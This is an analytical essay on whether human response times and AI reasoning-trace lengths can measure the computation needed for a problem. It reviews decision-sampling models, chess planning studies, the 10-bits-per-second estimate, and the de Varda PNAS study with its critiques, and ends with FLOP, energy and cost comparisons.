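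Even with both kinds of data, the estimated number of samples depends on how long we assume each one lasts. In the last row of the table, a person takes about 13 samples of 50 milliseconds. If each sample instead lasts 12.6 milliseconds and favours the correct answer only 55% of the time, and the person waits for a lead of eight, they take about 53 samples with the same accuracy and average response time. The diffusion model treats evidence as a continuous flow, so it has no separate steps to count.

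As with the monkey experiments, results from these tasks may not carry over to the ten-minute problem. *Performance-contingent reward increases the use of congruent distracting information* notes that researchers usually apply the diffusion model to very fast choices between two options, and cites a task lasting several seconds as an exception.

### Deciding from very few samples

A sample can also be something a person imagines. Vul and colleagues give the example of a driver choosing between a bridge and a tunnel on the way to the airport. The driver could imagine one pattern of traffic and take whichever route would be faster, or imagine many patterns and take the route that is faster in most of them.

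Imagining many patterns is only a little better than imagining one. Suppose the chance that the better-looking route really is faster is equally likely to be anything from 50% to 100%. A driver would choose correctly 50% of the time by guessing at random, 67% by imagining one pattern, 70% by imagining three, and 75% by knowing the chance exactly. The first pattern provides two-thirds of the possible improvement over guessing.

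Vul and colleagues then ask how many samples someone should take when making many decisions in a row and trying to earn as much as possible per hour. If a wrong choice loses as much as a right one earns, and carrying out a choice takes less than about ten times as long as drawing one sample, the best strategy is to take one sample per decision. Methods that stop as soon as the evidence is clear also use very few samples.

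Some evidence suggests that people estimate from only a few samples. In one study, participants predicted quantities such as the total baking time of a cake that had already been in the oven for 45 minutes. The median prediction was close to what someone with perfect knowledge of baking times would give, but individual predictions varied as if each person had thought of only one or a few cakes. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei found that a simple rule using a small sample could account for the results, and doubted that people were using anything like full statistical reasoning. Vul and colleagues reply that using a few samples can be the best way to approximate such reasoning when time is short.

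A mathematician may need more than a few samples, because one wrong step in a proof can invalidate everything that follows, and there may be no other decisions waiting that make it worth hurrying. The amount of computation per sample can also vary. Imagining traffic across a city could take far more neural activity than noticing which way some dots are moving, even though each counts as one sample in its own model.

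### Counting positions in games

Games offer a more natural unit of thought, since a player can consider one position at a time. In research published in 1946, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot showed chess players unfamiliar positions and asked them to think aloud while choosing a move. Players typically mentioned only a few dozen moves over several minutes. Grandmasters chose better moves than strong amateurs but did not look much further ahead.

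Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could examine about 200 million positions a second. In ten minutes it could examine 1.2 × 10¹¹, more than a billion times as many as a player who considers fewer than a hundred. This difference in search does not mean that the player does a billion times less computation. If a brain with a capacity of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s devotes all of it to 50 positions over ten minutes, it has about 10¹⁶ FLOP available for each. Some of this may go into recognising patterns that Deep Blue could find only by searching.

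People may also leave out much of what they consider when they think aloud. For this reason, and because nobody can observe planning directly, researchers now mostly fit computer models to the moves people choose, according to Kuperwajs and colleagues. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the most thorough attempts, based on a game where players try to get four pieces in a row on a four-by-nine board.

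Their model gives each position a rough score based on patterns of pieces, then explores the continuations that look best. It ignores unpromising moves and sometimes overlooks a pattern, as people do. The researchers fitted the model to each player's moves and defined the player's planning depth as the length of the best sequence the model found, counting moves by both sides. The model predicted about 41% of the moves it had not been fitted to. It also predicted some of the variation in response times, with an average correlation of 0.35.

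The fitted planning depth was usually four to six moves, which is higher than in some earlier studies and higher than players' own accounts suggest. Van Opheusden and colleagues point out that the model plans the later moves only loosely. It also ends its search at a random point, so it often keeps searching after its choice has stopped changing. A person who stops sooner would need fewer steps to make the same move.

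Planning depth is also different from the number of positions considered. A player who looks five moves ahead along a single line considers five positions. If the player considers three options at every move, the total is 363. To estimate the number of mental steps from planning depth, researchers also need to know how many alternatives the player considers at each move.

The same study shows why response time is a poor guide to the number of steps when people have different amounts of practice. Thirty people played over five sessions. In later sessions they played faster, yet the researchers inferred from their model that the players were planning further ahead and overlooking less. Average playing strength rose by about 90 points on the Elo scale, where a 100-point advantage means an expected score of about 64%. The researchers attribute 36 points of the gain to deeper planning and 46 to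 better attention.

When the researchers gave another 30 people limits of 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move, players planned more deeply under the longer limits but did not play measurably better. In the fitted model, they also overlooked more patterns when they had more time, which cancelled out the benefit of deeper planning.

New players seem to search much less than experienced ones. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 238 people judged how fair various board games were before playing them. The model that best matched their judgements looks only one move ahead at each turn and simulates about five to seven complete games. A model that looks about five moves ahead evaluates some 500 times as many board positions but matched the judgements less well. An estimate of mental steps based on experienced players could therefore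 be far too high for someone new to a problem.

People also seem to adjust how far ahead they plan to suit the problem. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* compares people's first attempts at puzzles with computer planners that look between one and eight moves ahead. For each group of puzzles, the planner that looked exactly as far ahead as the puzzles required was most often the best match for people's attempts.

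Researchers still disagree about whether experts play better mainly because they search more or because they recognise more patterns. *Searching for answers* (Gobet and Waters, 2023) takes up this debate in response to van Opheusden's study. A player who recognises a strong move immediately may consider very few positions, and counting those positions would leave out most of what makes the player good.

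### When chess players stop to think

A person may think longer about a problem because they decided that more thought was worthwhile, even if the problem doesn't require more steps. Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, using 12.49 million games from the website Lichess, which records how long players take over each move.

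For each position, the researchers ran the chess program Stockfish twice, once looking only one move ahead and once to a depth of 15. They used the deeper search to estimate the chance of winning after each of the two resulting moves, and took the difference as the benefit of thinking. In one example, the move from the shallow search takes a pawn with the queen, which allows the opponent to force checkmate. The deep search finds a queen move that prevents this, so the benefit of thinking is large. In many other positions both searches give the same move and the benefit is zero.

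Players took longer when the benefit was greater, in every type of game the researchers examined. In games with 60 seconds per player, they spent about 0.67 seconds longer on a move when the benefit was 0.4 (an extra 40 percentage points in the chance of winning) than when it was zero. In ten-minute games, where players had ten times as long, the same difference in benefit added about 6.7 seconds, which is also ten times as much.

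The relationship was stronger among better players, an effect Russek and colleagues describe as reliable but modest. The effect remained when they replaced the shallow search with a program trained to imitate weaker players, so it probably didn't arise only because Stockfish plays more like an expert.

Players cannot know in advance whether thinking will change their mind, so the researchers made a second estimate of the benefit, based on how uncertain the value of each move was before a deeper search. This estimate predicted thinking time better than the first. If another move could plausibly have turned out better, players slowed down even when the deep search chose the same move as the shallow one, so some thinking time goes into checking a choice that does not change.

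Thinking also uses up time on the clock, and a player who runs out of time loses. Russek and colleagues measured how players' chances of winning fell as their clocks ran down, then calculated how long it would be worth thinking about a move. The calculation reproduced the overall pattern, with thinking time rising more and more slowly as the benefit of thinking increased. But it predicted that players would speed up steadily as their time ran down, whereas real players were slowest when they had an intermediate amount left. The researchers do not claim that players calculate whether the benefit of thinking is worth the time, and they note that response times often rise in a similar way when a choice is simply harder.

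How long a person spends on a mathematics problem may therefore depend partly on how much the answer matters and how much time is available. The same person might give up after two minutes in a quiz but continue for an hour in an examination. Comparing the difficulty of two problems by response time is safest when the rewards and time limits are the same.

### The estimate of 10 bits per second

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) measures human speed by the rate at which people process information. It estimates that people perceive, decide and act at about 10 bits per second, while their senses take in about 10⁹. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Choosing one of 1,000 equally likely possibilities takes about 10 bits, because ten such questions can distinguish 1,024 possibilities.

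When some actions are more likely than others, the uncertainty about what a person will do next is the entropy:

> *H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

Here *pᵢ* is the probability of each possible action. Zheng and Meister subtract the uncertainty that remains after accounting for the task and the person's earlier actions, because they regard it as noise. If a typist copies a manuscript perfectly, there is nothing to subtract. An advanced typist types about 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits per second. Variations in how hard the typist presses the keys do not count because they do not affect the task.

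The results for other activities are mostly within a factor of five of this figure:

| Activity | Calculation | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 digits in 5 minutes | 4.9 |
| Typing English | 10 characters per second at 1 bit each | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 65 bits in 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 226 bits in 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
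| Recognising objects in drawings | About 20 bits in half a second | 40 |

Several of these figures come from world records, so most people would be slower. The tasks also differ in what they require. A speedcuber doesn't have to move quickly while studying the cube, but takes in information at about the same rate as a typist produces it. This suggests that finger speed is not the main limit.

For the senses, Zheng and Meister start with the eye's cone cells, which detect light and colour. They estimate that one cone can transmit about 270 bits per second, so the 6 million cones in an eye can transmit about 1.6 × 10⁹ bits per second. This is roughly 10⁸ times the information rate of human behaviour. The cones reach this capacity only if each one receives strong, rapidly changing light that is independent of the light reaching its neighbours. In an ordinary scene, neighbouring cones receive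 similar light and transmit much less information. The optic nerve has a capacity of about 10⁸ bits per second or less, so using that figure instead would lower the ratio at least tenfold.

Many people feel that they take in far more than 10 bits each second, but Zheng and Meister argue that the impression of a detailed visual scene is largely an illusion. People see little detail outside the centre of their gaze, they say, and remember little of what they did not attend to. They also doubt that photographic memory exists, because anyone who had it should easily win memory competitions.

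A more serious objection is that much of what the brain does is unconscious. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but thought that including processes such as walking could give much higher rates (*Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study*, 2025). A person walking over rough ground constantly adjusts many muscles, and it is hard to say which adjustments count as signal and which as noise. Zheng and Meister acknowledge that their method does not work well for activities without a clear standard of success, such as dancing.

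Zheng and Meister do consider one kind of unconscious processing, the visual system's adaptation to what an animal sees as it grows up. Researchers raised kittens in surroundings painted with vertical stripes, which changed the wiring of their visual cortex. Zheng and Meister calculate that learning the restricted range of angles required only about 2 bits. This is a good argument that the brain can change a great deal in response to little information, but it does not address Sauerbrei's point about the control of movement.

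### Why the output rate does not measure computation

The figure of 10 bits per second measures how much information passes through a person's behaviour, not how much work the brain does to produce each bit. If the answer to the ten-minute problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, it contains at most 10 bits, or 0.017 bits per second over the ten minutes. A student who has memorised the answer and writes it down in two seconds reaches 5 bits per second while doing much less mathematics.

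The same thing is clearer in machines, because engineers can count their operations. The image classifier EfficientNet-B2, which Carlsmith used in his estimate of the visual cortex, takes about 10⁹ FLOP to choose one of 1,000 categories, or about 10⁸ FLOP per bit of output. A chip that adds two 32-bit numbers can produce up to 32 bits with one operation. Deep Blue typically chose from 30 or 40 legal moves, which takes about 5 bits to specify. If it spent three minutes on a move, its output rate was 0.03 bits per second, even though it could have examined 36 billion positions in that time.

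Zheng and Meister are puzzled that the brain uses billions of neurons to produce so little output, when one detailed model of simple decisions needs only 2,000 neurons. One explanation they offer is that many neurons help the brain switch rapidly between small tasks, such as checking a mirror and reading a road sign while driving. They do not suggest that the brain does only ten operations a second.

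The estimate is more useful for judging how much we can learn from people's reports of their thinking. Zheng and Meister estimate that a person listening comfortably to spoken English takes in about 13 bits per second. At that rate, someone who thinks aloud for all ten minutes of the problem conveys about 8,000 bits, or one kilobyte. De Groot's players could not have described most of what happened in their brains, even if they had been aware of it.

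### What response times leave out

A person may spend some of the ten minutes on unrelated thoughts, and the shorter lapses are hard to notice. In four in a row, players may miss a winning pattern even while looking at the board, and they may not know they missed it.

The time needed to move matters most for quick answers. In the dots example, 300 milliseconds of non-decision time made up two-thirds of the fastest response. The same delay would be a negligible part of the ten-minute problem if the person only pressed a button at the end, but writing out a proof could take several minutes. People can think while they write, so subtracting all the writing time would remove some of the time spent reasoning.

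People may do some of the work on a problem when nobody is timing them. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe evidence that people plan during rest periods between trials and when they receive a reward, as well as when they have to choose. Someone who leaves a problem unfinished and returns to it after lunch may have made progress in between. The recorded response time could then be shorter than the time they spent working on the problem, even if it includes every minute at the desk.

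Practice can eliminate steps. In one model that Kuperwajs and colleagues discuss, a person plans a few moves ahead, then judges the resulting position by habit instead of planning further. A mathematician who has solved many similar problems might recognise the right method and finish the ten-minute problem in 20 seconds. That allows at most 4,000 neural steps in sequence, compared with 120,000 for the student who takes ten minutes. The mathematician did much of the work during years of practice, which counts as the human equivalent of training.

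## Do AI reasoning traces measure human effort

Response times don't show how many mental steps a person took, but engineers can count every token in a reasoning model's trace. In 2025 researchers reported that models write longer traces on the problems that take people longer, and later experiments have mostly confirmed this. We can use trace length to learn something about which problems are hard, but not to measure how much computation a person does on any of them.

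### Seconds and tokens on seven tasks

Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues published *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* in PNAS in November 2025. They compared people's response times with the length of the traces written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They counted tokens instead of timing the model because its speed depends more on the hardware than on its effort on a problem, according to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*.

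DeepSeek trained R1 partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers and so makes the reasoning that led to them more likely. DeepSeek was not trying to imitate human effort. According to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the prompt for R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, required the model to write its reasoning before its answer but did not specify how to reason.

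An early version of the study covered four kinds of reasoning, and the published version has seven tasks. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) and *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) later reused the data and reported the number of problems and participants.

| Task | Problems | People |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic written in digits | 84 | 60, for both kinds of arithmetic |
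| Arithmetic written in words | 84 | the same 60 |
| Syllogisms | 32 | 24 |
| Formal logic (judging whether statements are consistent) | 20 | 84 |
| Relational reasoning (working out how things compare from a chain of comparisons) | 84 | 310 |
| Intuitive reasoning (physical and social causes in short stories) | 144 | 58 |
| ARC puzzles (working out how one coloured grid becomes another) | 400 | 4,091 attempts |

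The human data for the last three tasks come from existing datasets. People's accuracy ranged from 72% on relational reasoning to 96% on arithmetic in digits, excluding the ARC puzzles.

*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, a follow-up by Yueqing Hu and Tianhong Wang, reports that the correlation between R1's trace length and people's response time within a task averaged 0.57. This is one of the two correlations that make up the main result. Correlations range from −1 to 1, where 1 means that two quantities rise together exactly along a straight line and 0 means that they have no linear relation. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one quantity that the other accounts for, so trace length accounts for about a third of the variation in how long people take.

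The correlations varied widely by task, from 0.34 to 0.89, according to *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (Davidson, 2025). The lower end is uncertain because *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) gives 0.27 for relational reasoning. De Varda and colleagues also found the pattern in five other models.

Across whole tasks rather than single problems, the correlation was 0.97. Arithmetic took people the least time and the model the fewest tokens, while the ARC puzzles took the most of both. This correlation is less impressive than it looks because it rests on only seven points, one for each task. The tasks also differ in ways that have little to do with reasoning. A short story takes longer to read than a sum, and people doing an ARC puzzle have to fill in a grid. Hu and Wang tested two other models on the same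 tasks without the ARC puzzles, and the correlation across the remaining six was about 0.89.

### Long traces for trivial problems

PNAS published three critical responses in 2026, and de Varda and colleagues replied to each. Hu and Wang summarise all three exchanges, though Hu wrote one of the criticisms and so is not neutral.

Ivan Vankov and colleagues argued that the length of a trace may reflect a wordy style learned in training rather than how much reasoning the problem requires. They pointed to long traces for problems as simple as 2 + 2. They also changed the reasoning effort setting on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and found that accuracy hardly changed on five of six tasks. If the extra tokens were necessary, accuracy should fall without them.

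De Varda and colleagues replied that traces are linked to accuracy and that their length tracks the main factors that make a problem complex. A long trace for 2 + 2 may only reflect the minimum that a model writes for any problem. Suppose a model writes 50 tokens for any problem plus 20 for each step. A one-step problem then takes 70 tokens and a ten-step problem takes 250. Trace length rises linearly with the number of steps, but the ten-step trace is only about 3.6 times as long as the one-step trace.

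*Counting on Thinking* (2026) gives some independent support to Vankov's side. Models that reasoned before answering could count letters, but they used more tokens when there were more letters, and they had to recount from scratch on every trial. If a person and a model both repeated the problems in one of de Varda's tasks for a month, the person's response times would fall, but the model's traces would not get shorter.

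Hu and Wang ran GPT-OSS-120B and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B at low, medium and high reasoning effort. The length of the models' reasoning traces matched human response times to almost the same degree at all three settings. They take this as a sign that the models learn in training how to divide their effort between problems, and that the setting only limits how much the models can write.

The experiment is a weak test, however, because the setting barely changed what the models wrote. On arithmetic, the traces were about as long at high effort as at low effort. Hu and Wang say when describing their method that a stable match would be uninformative if the setting failed to change the traces. Their statistical tests were also inconclusive. Their Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data, were between 0.41 and 0.43. Values below 1 favour the hypothesis that effort makes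 no difference, but only values below a third count as moderate evidence for it.

The same problem weakens Vankov's experiment, because we would expect little drop in accuracy if turning down the effort hardly shortens the trace. In a separate test, Arthur found that more effort improved accuracy on the hardest third of problems.

Hu and Wang's results on arithmetic are better evidence that traces get longer as problems get harder. They compared easier and harder problems in four ways: addition with subtraction, sums without and with carrying, two numbers with three, and one-digit with two-digit numbers. Testing both models on problems written in digits and in words gave 16 comparisons at each effort setting. The harder version had the longer average trace in 47 of the 48 comparisons across all settings. The effort setting made so little difference that this is closer to 16 pieces of evidence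 than 48. Some of the comparisons would also favor the harder version however the model allocates its effort, since adding three numbers takes more writing than adding two.

Carrying reliably slowed people down when the problems were in digits but not when they were in words. GPT-OSS-120B's trace lengths showed the same pattern, but the smaller model's did not. A general tendency toward long traces would not easily explain the larger model's result.

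The benefit of a longer trace also depends on the problem. In an experiment reported in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), R1 multiplied pairs of numbers, trying each pair six times. It always succeeded with numbers of up to six digits, regardless of trace length, and almost always failed with numbers of more than twelve. For numbers of seven to twelve digits, accuracy rose with trace length up to a point and then fell. Two traces of the same length might therefore contain very different amounts of useful work.

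### Whether the trace reflects the computation

Yueqing Hu objected in PNAS that the tokens may be scaffolding. Each token a model writes affects the ones that come after it, so the text can help the model reach an answer without being an accurate record of how it did so. De Varda and colleagues replied that a trace does not have to be accurate for its length to predict human response times. People's descriptions of their own thinking are not a transparent record either, but psychologists still find them useful.

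De Varda had already made part of Hu's point to MIT News. He said the traces often contain errors or nonsense even when the answer is right, so the real computation probably doesn't happen in words. Models also compute without writing down the steps, and on some tasks they can do as well with meaningless filler tokens as with written reasoning. A token count is therefore an imperfect measure of a model's computation too.

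The reply is a good defence of using traces for prediction. A teacher could guess which exam questions were hardest from how much rough paper the students used, even if most of what they wrote was crossed out or wrong. But the teacher could not work out from their rough work how many steps each student took.

Marin Dujmović objected more generally that two systems can behave alike without working alike. He used the analogy of a bird and a car. We might add that both take longer to make longer journeys, so their journey times would be strongly correlated, but we couldn't learn from that correlation that the bird flaps its wings and the car burns petrol.

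De Varda and colleagues accepted that they had not shown that people and models share a mechanism. They said that the match in behaviour needs explaining, and that the explanation may lie in the demands of the problems. Two systems that adapt to the same tasks may both learn to spend more effort where more is needed. This is plausible, but if people and models may use entirely different procedures, we can't use the number of operations in a model to estimate the number in a brain.

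An older result fits the idea that people and models simply find the same problems hard. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) tested language models that predate reasoning models and so produced no long traces to count. The models were less certain on problems that people answered more slowly, with a smaller gap between the probabilities they gave to the possible answers.

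### Models that learn by imitation

Some of the match might come from training on examples in which harder problems had longer solutions. Hu and colleagues tested a version of this idea using distillation, a cheap way to make a small reasoning model by training an ordinary model to reproduce traces written by a stronger one. The paper's title refers to a Chinese idiom about someone who tries to copy how people walk in the city of Handan and forgets how to walk normally.

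The researchers compared R1 with six models trained to imitate its traces. They also tested earlier versions of those six models, from before that training, and DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model related to R1. They asked the earlier versions to think step by step, then counted all the text the models wrote. The test used the same human data as before, without the ARC puzzles.

| Models | Average correlation with human response time |
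|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.56 |
| Six models before imitation training | 0.53 |
| The same six models after imitation training | 0.34 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that a human-like division of effort emerges from reinforcement learning and that models can't pick it up by copying. The fall from 0.53 to 0.34 is good evidence that copying doesn't work. The evidence that reinforcement learning produces the human-like pattern is weaker, because models that had no such training in reasoning already showed most of the match. Arthur's experiment had a similar result. R1's correlation with people's response times was 0.33 and V3's was 0.20, but the difference could be due to chance.

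Their explanation for the fall is also incomplete. They found that imitation training multiplied the tokens a model used per correct answer by about 2.44, and suggest that the models lengthen every trace by a fixed factor, however hard the problem. But making every trace 2.44 times as long would not change the correlation between trace length and human response times, so the training must also have changed which problems got the longer traces.

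While this happened, the six models' average accuracy on the problems rose from 85.7% to 90.0%. Trace lengths therefore don't have to match human response times closely for a model to solve the problems, and they can become a worse guide to human effort as the model improves.

### Success, failure and giving up

All of these correlations compare different problems. Wang compared attempts at the same problem, using data from three of de Varda's seven tasks and six reasoning models. On the ARC puzzles, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, whereas the models' failed attempts had traces about 26% longer than their successful ones.

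Some people probably gave up on the puzzles, since the fastest quarter of failed attempts had a median of 16 changes to the grid, compared with 79 for the slowest quarter. When Wang took the number of changes into account, the link between success and longer attempts shrank by about half. By contrast, the models' failed traces on the ARC puzzles contained more hesitation, with words such as "wait" and "actually", than their successful ones, even after allowing for length.

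The intuitive reasoning task showed the same pattern, though less clearly. Failed model traces were about 39% longer than successful ones, but the difference between people's successes and failures was too small to be reliable. In relational reasoning, by contrast, successful attempts were longer for both people and models when Wang analysed them separately. Analysing them together reversed the result for the models, but each model had made only five to eight errors, so both results for the models are weak evidence.

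These results support only limited conclusions about any one person or model. Each model attempted each problem once, so we can compare models but not repeated attempts by the same model. The human data do not identify participants, and people who work slowly may also be more careful or more determined.

Other researchers have also linked long traces to wrong answers. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, a 2026 paper on reasoning about what other people believe, reports that errors cluster among extremely long responses, most clearly on the most complex of three tests. *How AI agents search* found that when AI agents looked up information, correct answers usually had shorter traces than wrong ones, but the differences were generally small and did not appear in every set-up.

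A long trace on the ten-minute problem could mean that the problem needs a lot of work or that the model is stuck. A person who was equally stuck might stop after two minutes, and their short response time would then be paired with the model's longest trace.

### Stories and social media posts

Researchers have also looked for the match on problems without formal structure. Arthur chose abductive reasoning, which means finding the best explanation for incomplete evidence. In one example, a man works at a Renaissance fair, and later the performers have to pretend that something was part of the act. Participants had to decide whether he had jumped up in front of everyone or, correctly, his phone had rung during a performance. There were 160 such problems, and each of the 120 participants did 40.

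Text length alone had a correlation of 0.67 with response time, because longer texts take longer to read. Arthur therefore removed the effect of length before comparing people with models. The remaining correlations for seven reasoning models ranged from 0.23 to 0.55. The best model accounted for 30% of the variation in response times, or 35% of what any model could have accounted for, given that the human averages would vary with different participants.

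A single trace is noisy, much as a single person's response time is. Arthur ran GPT-OSS-20B 25 times on each problem, with some randomness in its choice of words, and averaging the trace lengths raised its correlation from 0.41 to 0.55. Such averages are useful for studying problems in general, but the ten-minute problem is about one person on one occasion. It is also far longer than any problem in this experiment, where the average participant finished the whole study in 9.2 minutes.

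Davidson's study shows how much difference averaging makes. The first version, released in August 2025, included three models, and the revised version includes six, along with 1,854 people. Each person saw 15 pairs of invented social media posts and chose the post in each pair that was more likely to break a hate speech policy. The choices had no correct answers, but Davidson could control their difficulty. A choice was easy if one post contained a much more offensive slur than the other. If both contained the same slur, people had to consider other things, such as the topic or the replies.

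People took 31% longer over pairs with the same slur. The models also wrote more, from 51% more for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 306% more for Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 9B. Davidson set the difficulty in advance and kept the posts in a common format, so this is better evidence that difficulty itself lengthens response times and traces than a correlation on existing problems would be.

For single decisions, though, the correlation between response time and trace length was only 0.15 to 0.19, so trace length accounted for no more than 4% of the variation in response time. When Davidson grouped the decisions into 28 combinations of slurs and compared the averages, the correlation rose to between 0.85 and 0.93. Averaging alone does not explain the rise, because the correlations stayed about as low as for single decisions when Davidson grouped the decisions at random. Trace length therefore predicts well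 which kinds of decision take people longer on average, but very poorly how long a particular person will take over a particular pair of posts.

### Why a correlation gives no exchange rate

Even a perfect correlation would not give the number of human operations that correspond to a token. The reason is in the formula. For two lists of numbers *x* and *y*, with averages *x̄* and *ȳ*, the correlation is:

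> *r* = Σ(*x* − *x̄*)(*y* − *ȳ*) ÷ √(Σ(*x* − *x̄*)² × Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²)

If we multiply every *y* by 1,000, the top and the bottom both become 1,000 times as large, so *r* stays the same. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a person and a model solve three problems, and we have two guesses about how much computation the person's brain does per second.

| Problem | Model's tokens | Person's time | Person's computation at 10¹³ FLOP/s | Person's computation at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s |
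|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 10 s | 10¹⁴ FLOP | 10¹⁷ FLOP |
| B | 500 | 20 s | 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP | 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP |
| C | 700 | 40 s | 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP | 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP |

The correlation between tokens and the person's computation is 0.95 with either guess, so we can't use it to choose between them. Yet if the model uses 10¹¹ FLOP per token, the person does about five times as much computation as the model on the first guess and about 5,000 times as much on the second. Most of the studies above use logarithms of the times and token counts, but that doesn't help us choose either. Multiplying every value by 1,000 adds 3 to its base-10 logarithm, and adding the same amount to every value doesn't change a correlation.

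Researchers could time people on some problems and fit a line that converts tokens into seconds. The line might then predict how long people would take on problem C without timing them on it. But this would estimate only the time, and the brain's capacity and the share of it used on the problem would be as uncertain as before.

The conversion would also depend on the model. In Davidson's study, OpenAI's o3 wrote an average of 304 reasoning tokens per decision and Qwen 3.5 9B wrote 2,101, although the grouped correlations with human response times were high for both. Converting tokens into FLOPs does not remove the difference between models. With the usual formula of two FLOPs per active parameter per token, the average trace took about 3.8 × 10¹³ FLOP for Qwen and about 2.5 × 10¹² for Moonshot AI's Kimi-VL. That is a 15-fold difference between two models making the same decisions, and there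 is no reason to prefer either one as the standard for a person.

Trace length is an unreliable measure even of relative effort. Across single decisions in Davidson's study, a trace twice as long was associated with a human response time only 6% to 21% longer, depending on the model. Nobody has shown that this relation holds for mathematics. If it did, a problem with a trace twice as long as the ten-minute problem's would take a person about 40 seconds to two minutes longer, rather than ten minutes longer.

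## Human and machine costs on the same problem

We can give a person and a model the same problem and compare how many FLOP, how many joules, and how much time or money each uses, even though we can't convert the model's tokens into the person's mental operations. The model may use less than the person on one measure and more on another, and even on a single measure the result can depend on what we include.

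To calculate FLOP, we need a model whose size is public. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters. It has 397 billion of them and uses 17 billion for each token. Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026), in *The Reasoning Tax*, ran it on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. At the cloud price of $3.60 per million tokens, the run came to $4.889, which implies about 6,800 tokens per question. If the model wrote that much on the ten-minute problem, the comparison would look like this:

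| Unit | Person | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | 6 × 10¹⁵ to 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 2.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP | Calculated from design and token count for the model, estimated for the person |
| Energy | 12,000 J in total, about 600 J above rest | About 2,100 J | Total measured for the brain, rise above rest uncertain; model's figure uses measured speed and assumed power |
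| Elapsed time | 600 s | About 70 s | Measurable with a clock on both sides; here the model's speed is assumed |
| Money | $25 at $150 an hour | 2.5 cents | A known price for the model, an assumed wage for the person |

### Which of them computes more

Qwen's 2.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP is below the whole of the human range, which comes from multiplying Carlsmith's estimates of the brain's capacity by 600 seconds. But other models are larger, and a mathematics problem may need a longer trace than a multiple-choice science question. A model with 100 billion active parameters that processed 20,000 tokens would use:

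> 2 × 10¹¹ × 20,000 = 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP

This is 17 times Qwen's figure and slightly below the low end of the human range. The result also changes if we count only part of the brain's activity. We could count 5% of its computation, to match the rise in its energy use, but this assumes that the two percentages are the same.

The table below divides the person's computation by the model's. The model computes more wherever the number is less than 1.

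| Brain's capacity and share counted | Qwen, one attempt | Larger model, one attempt | Larger model, 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP/s, all of it | 26 | 1.5 | 0.015 |
| 10¹³ FLOP/s, 5% | 1.3 | 0.075 | 0.00075 |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, all of it | 2,600 | 150 | 1.5 |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, 5% | 130 | 7.5 | 0.075 |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, all of it | 260,000 | 15,000 | 150 |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, 5% | 13,000 | 750 | 7.5 |

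In almost every case, the person computes more than a model does in a single attempt. The exception is at the low end, where the person computes slightly more than the larger model if the whole brain is counted, but the model computes 13 times as much as the person if only 5% of the brain is counted. If the larger model makes 100 attempts, it computes more than the person in half of the cases.

A hundred attempts is not an unreasonable number for a problem that a model rarely solves. If the attempts are independent and someone can recognise a correct answer, the average cost of a solution is:

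> cost per solution = cost per attempt ÷ chance of success

A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts therefore uses an average of 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per solution, plus the computation needed to check the answers. The same correction applies to people. If four in ten people solve the ten-minute problem, and those who fail also spend ten minutes on it, each solution takes an average of 25 minutes of human work.

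The model's figure can also be much lower, because models can solve some problems without writing out steps. If the larger model read the 200-token problem and immediately gave a 50-token answer, it would use 5 × 10¹³ FLOP. The person would then do at least six times as much computation by every estimate in the table.

### Energy per answer

Google reported in August 2025 that a median text prompt to its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours, or about 860 joules. This includes the energy used for cooling the data centre and running the idle machines that Google keeps ready for busy periods. Counting only the AI chips while they were working would have given 0.10 watt-hours. The figure covers everyday prompts, many of which probably take far less text to answer than a hard mathematics problem.

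For a longer answer, we can start from the speed that Wani and colleagues measured. On a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B processed 44,400 tokens a second across all the requests it was handling. They did not report energy use, but such a server draws something like 14 kilowatts at full load. This gives:

> 14,000 joules per second ÷ 44,400 tokens per second ≈ 0.32 joules per token

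Generating an answer of 6,800 tokens would then use about 2,100 joules. That is less than a fifth of the 12,000 joules the brain uses in ten minutes, but more than three times the 600 joules it uses beyond what it would use at rest. Which of the two uses less energy therefore depends on whether we count the energy the brain would have used anyway.

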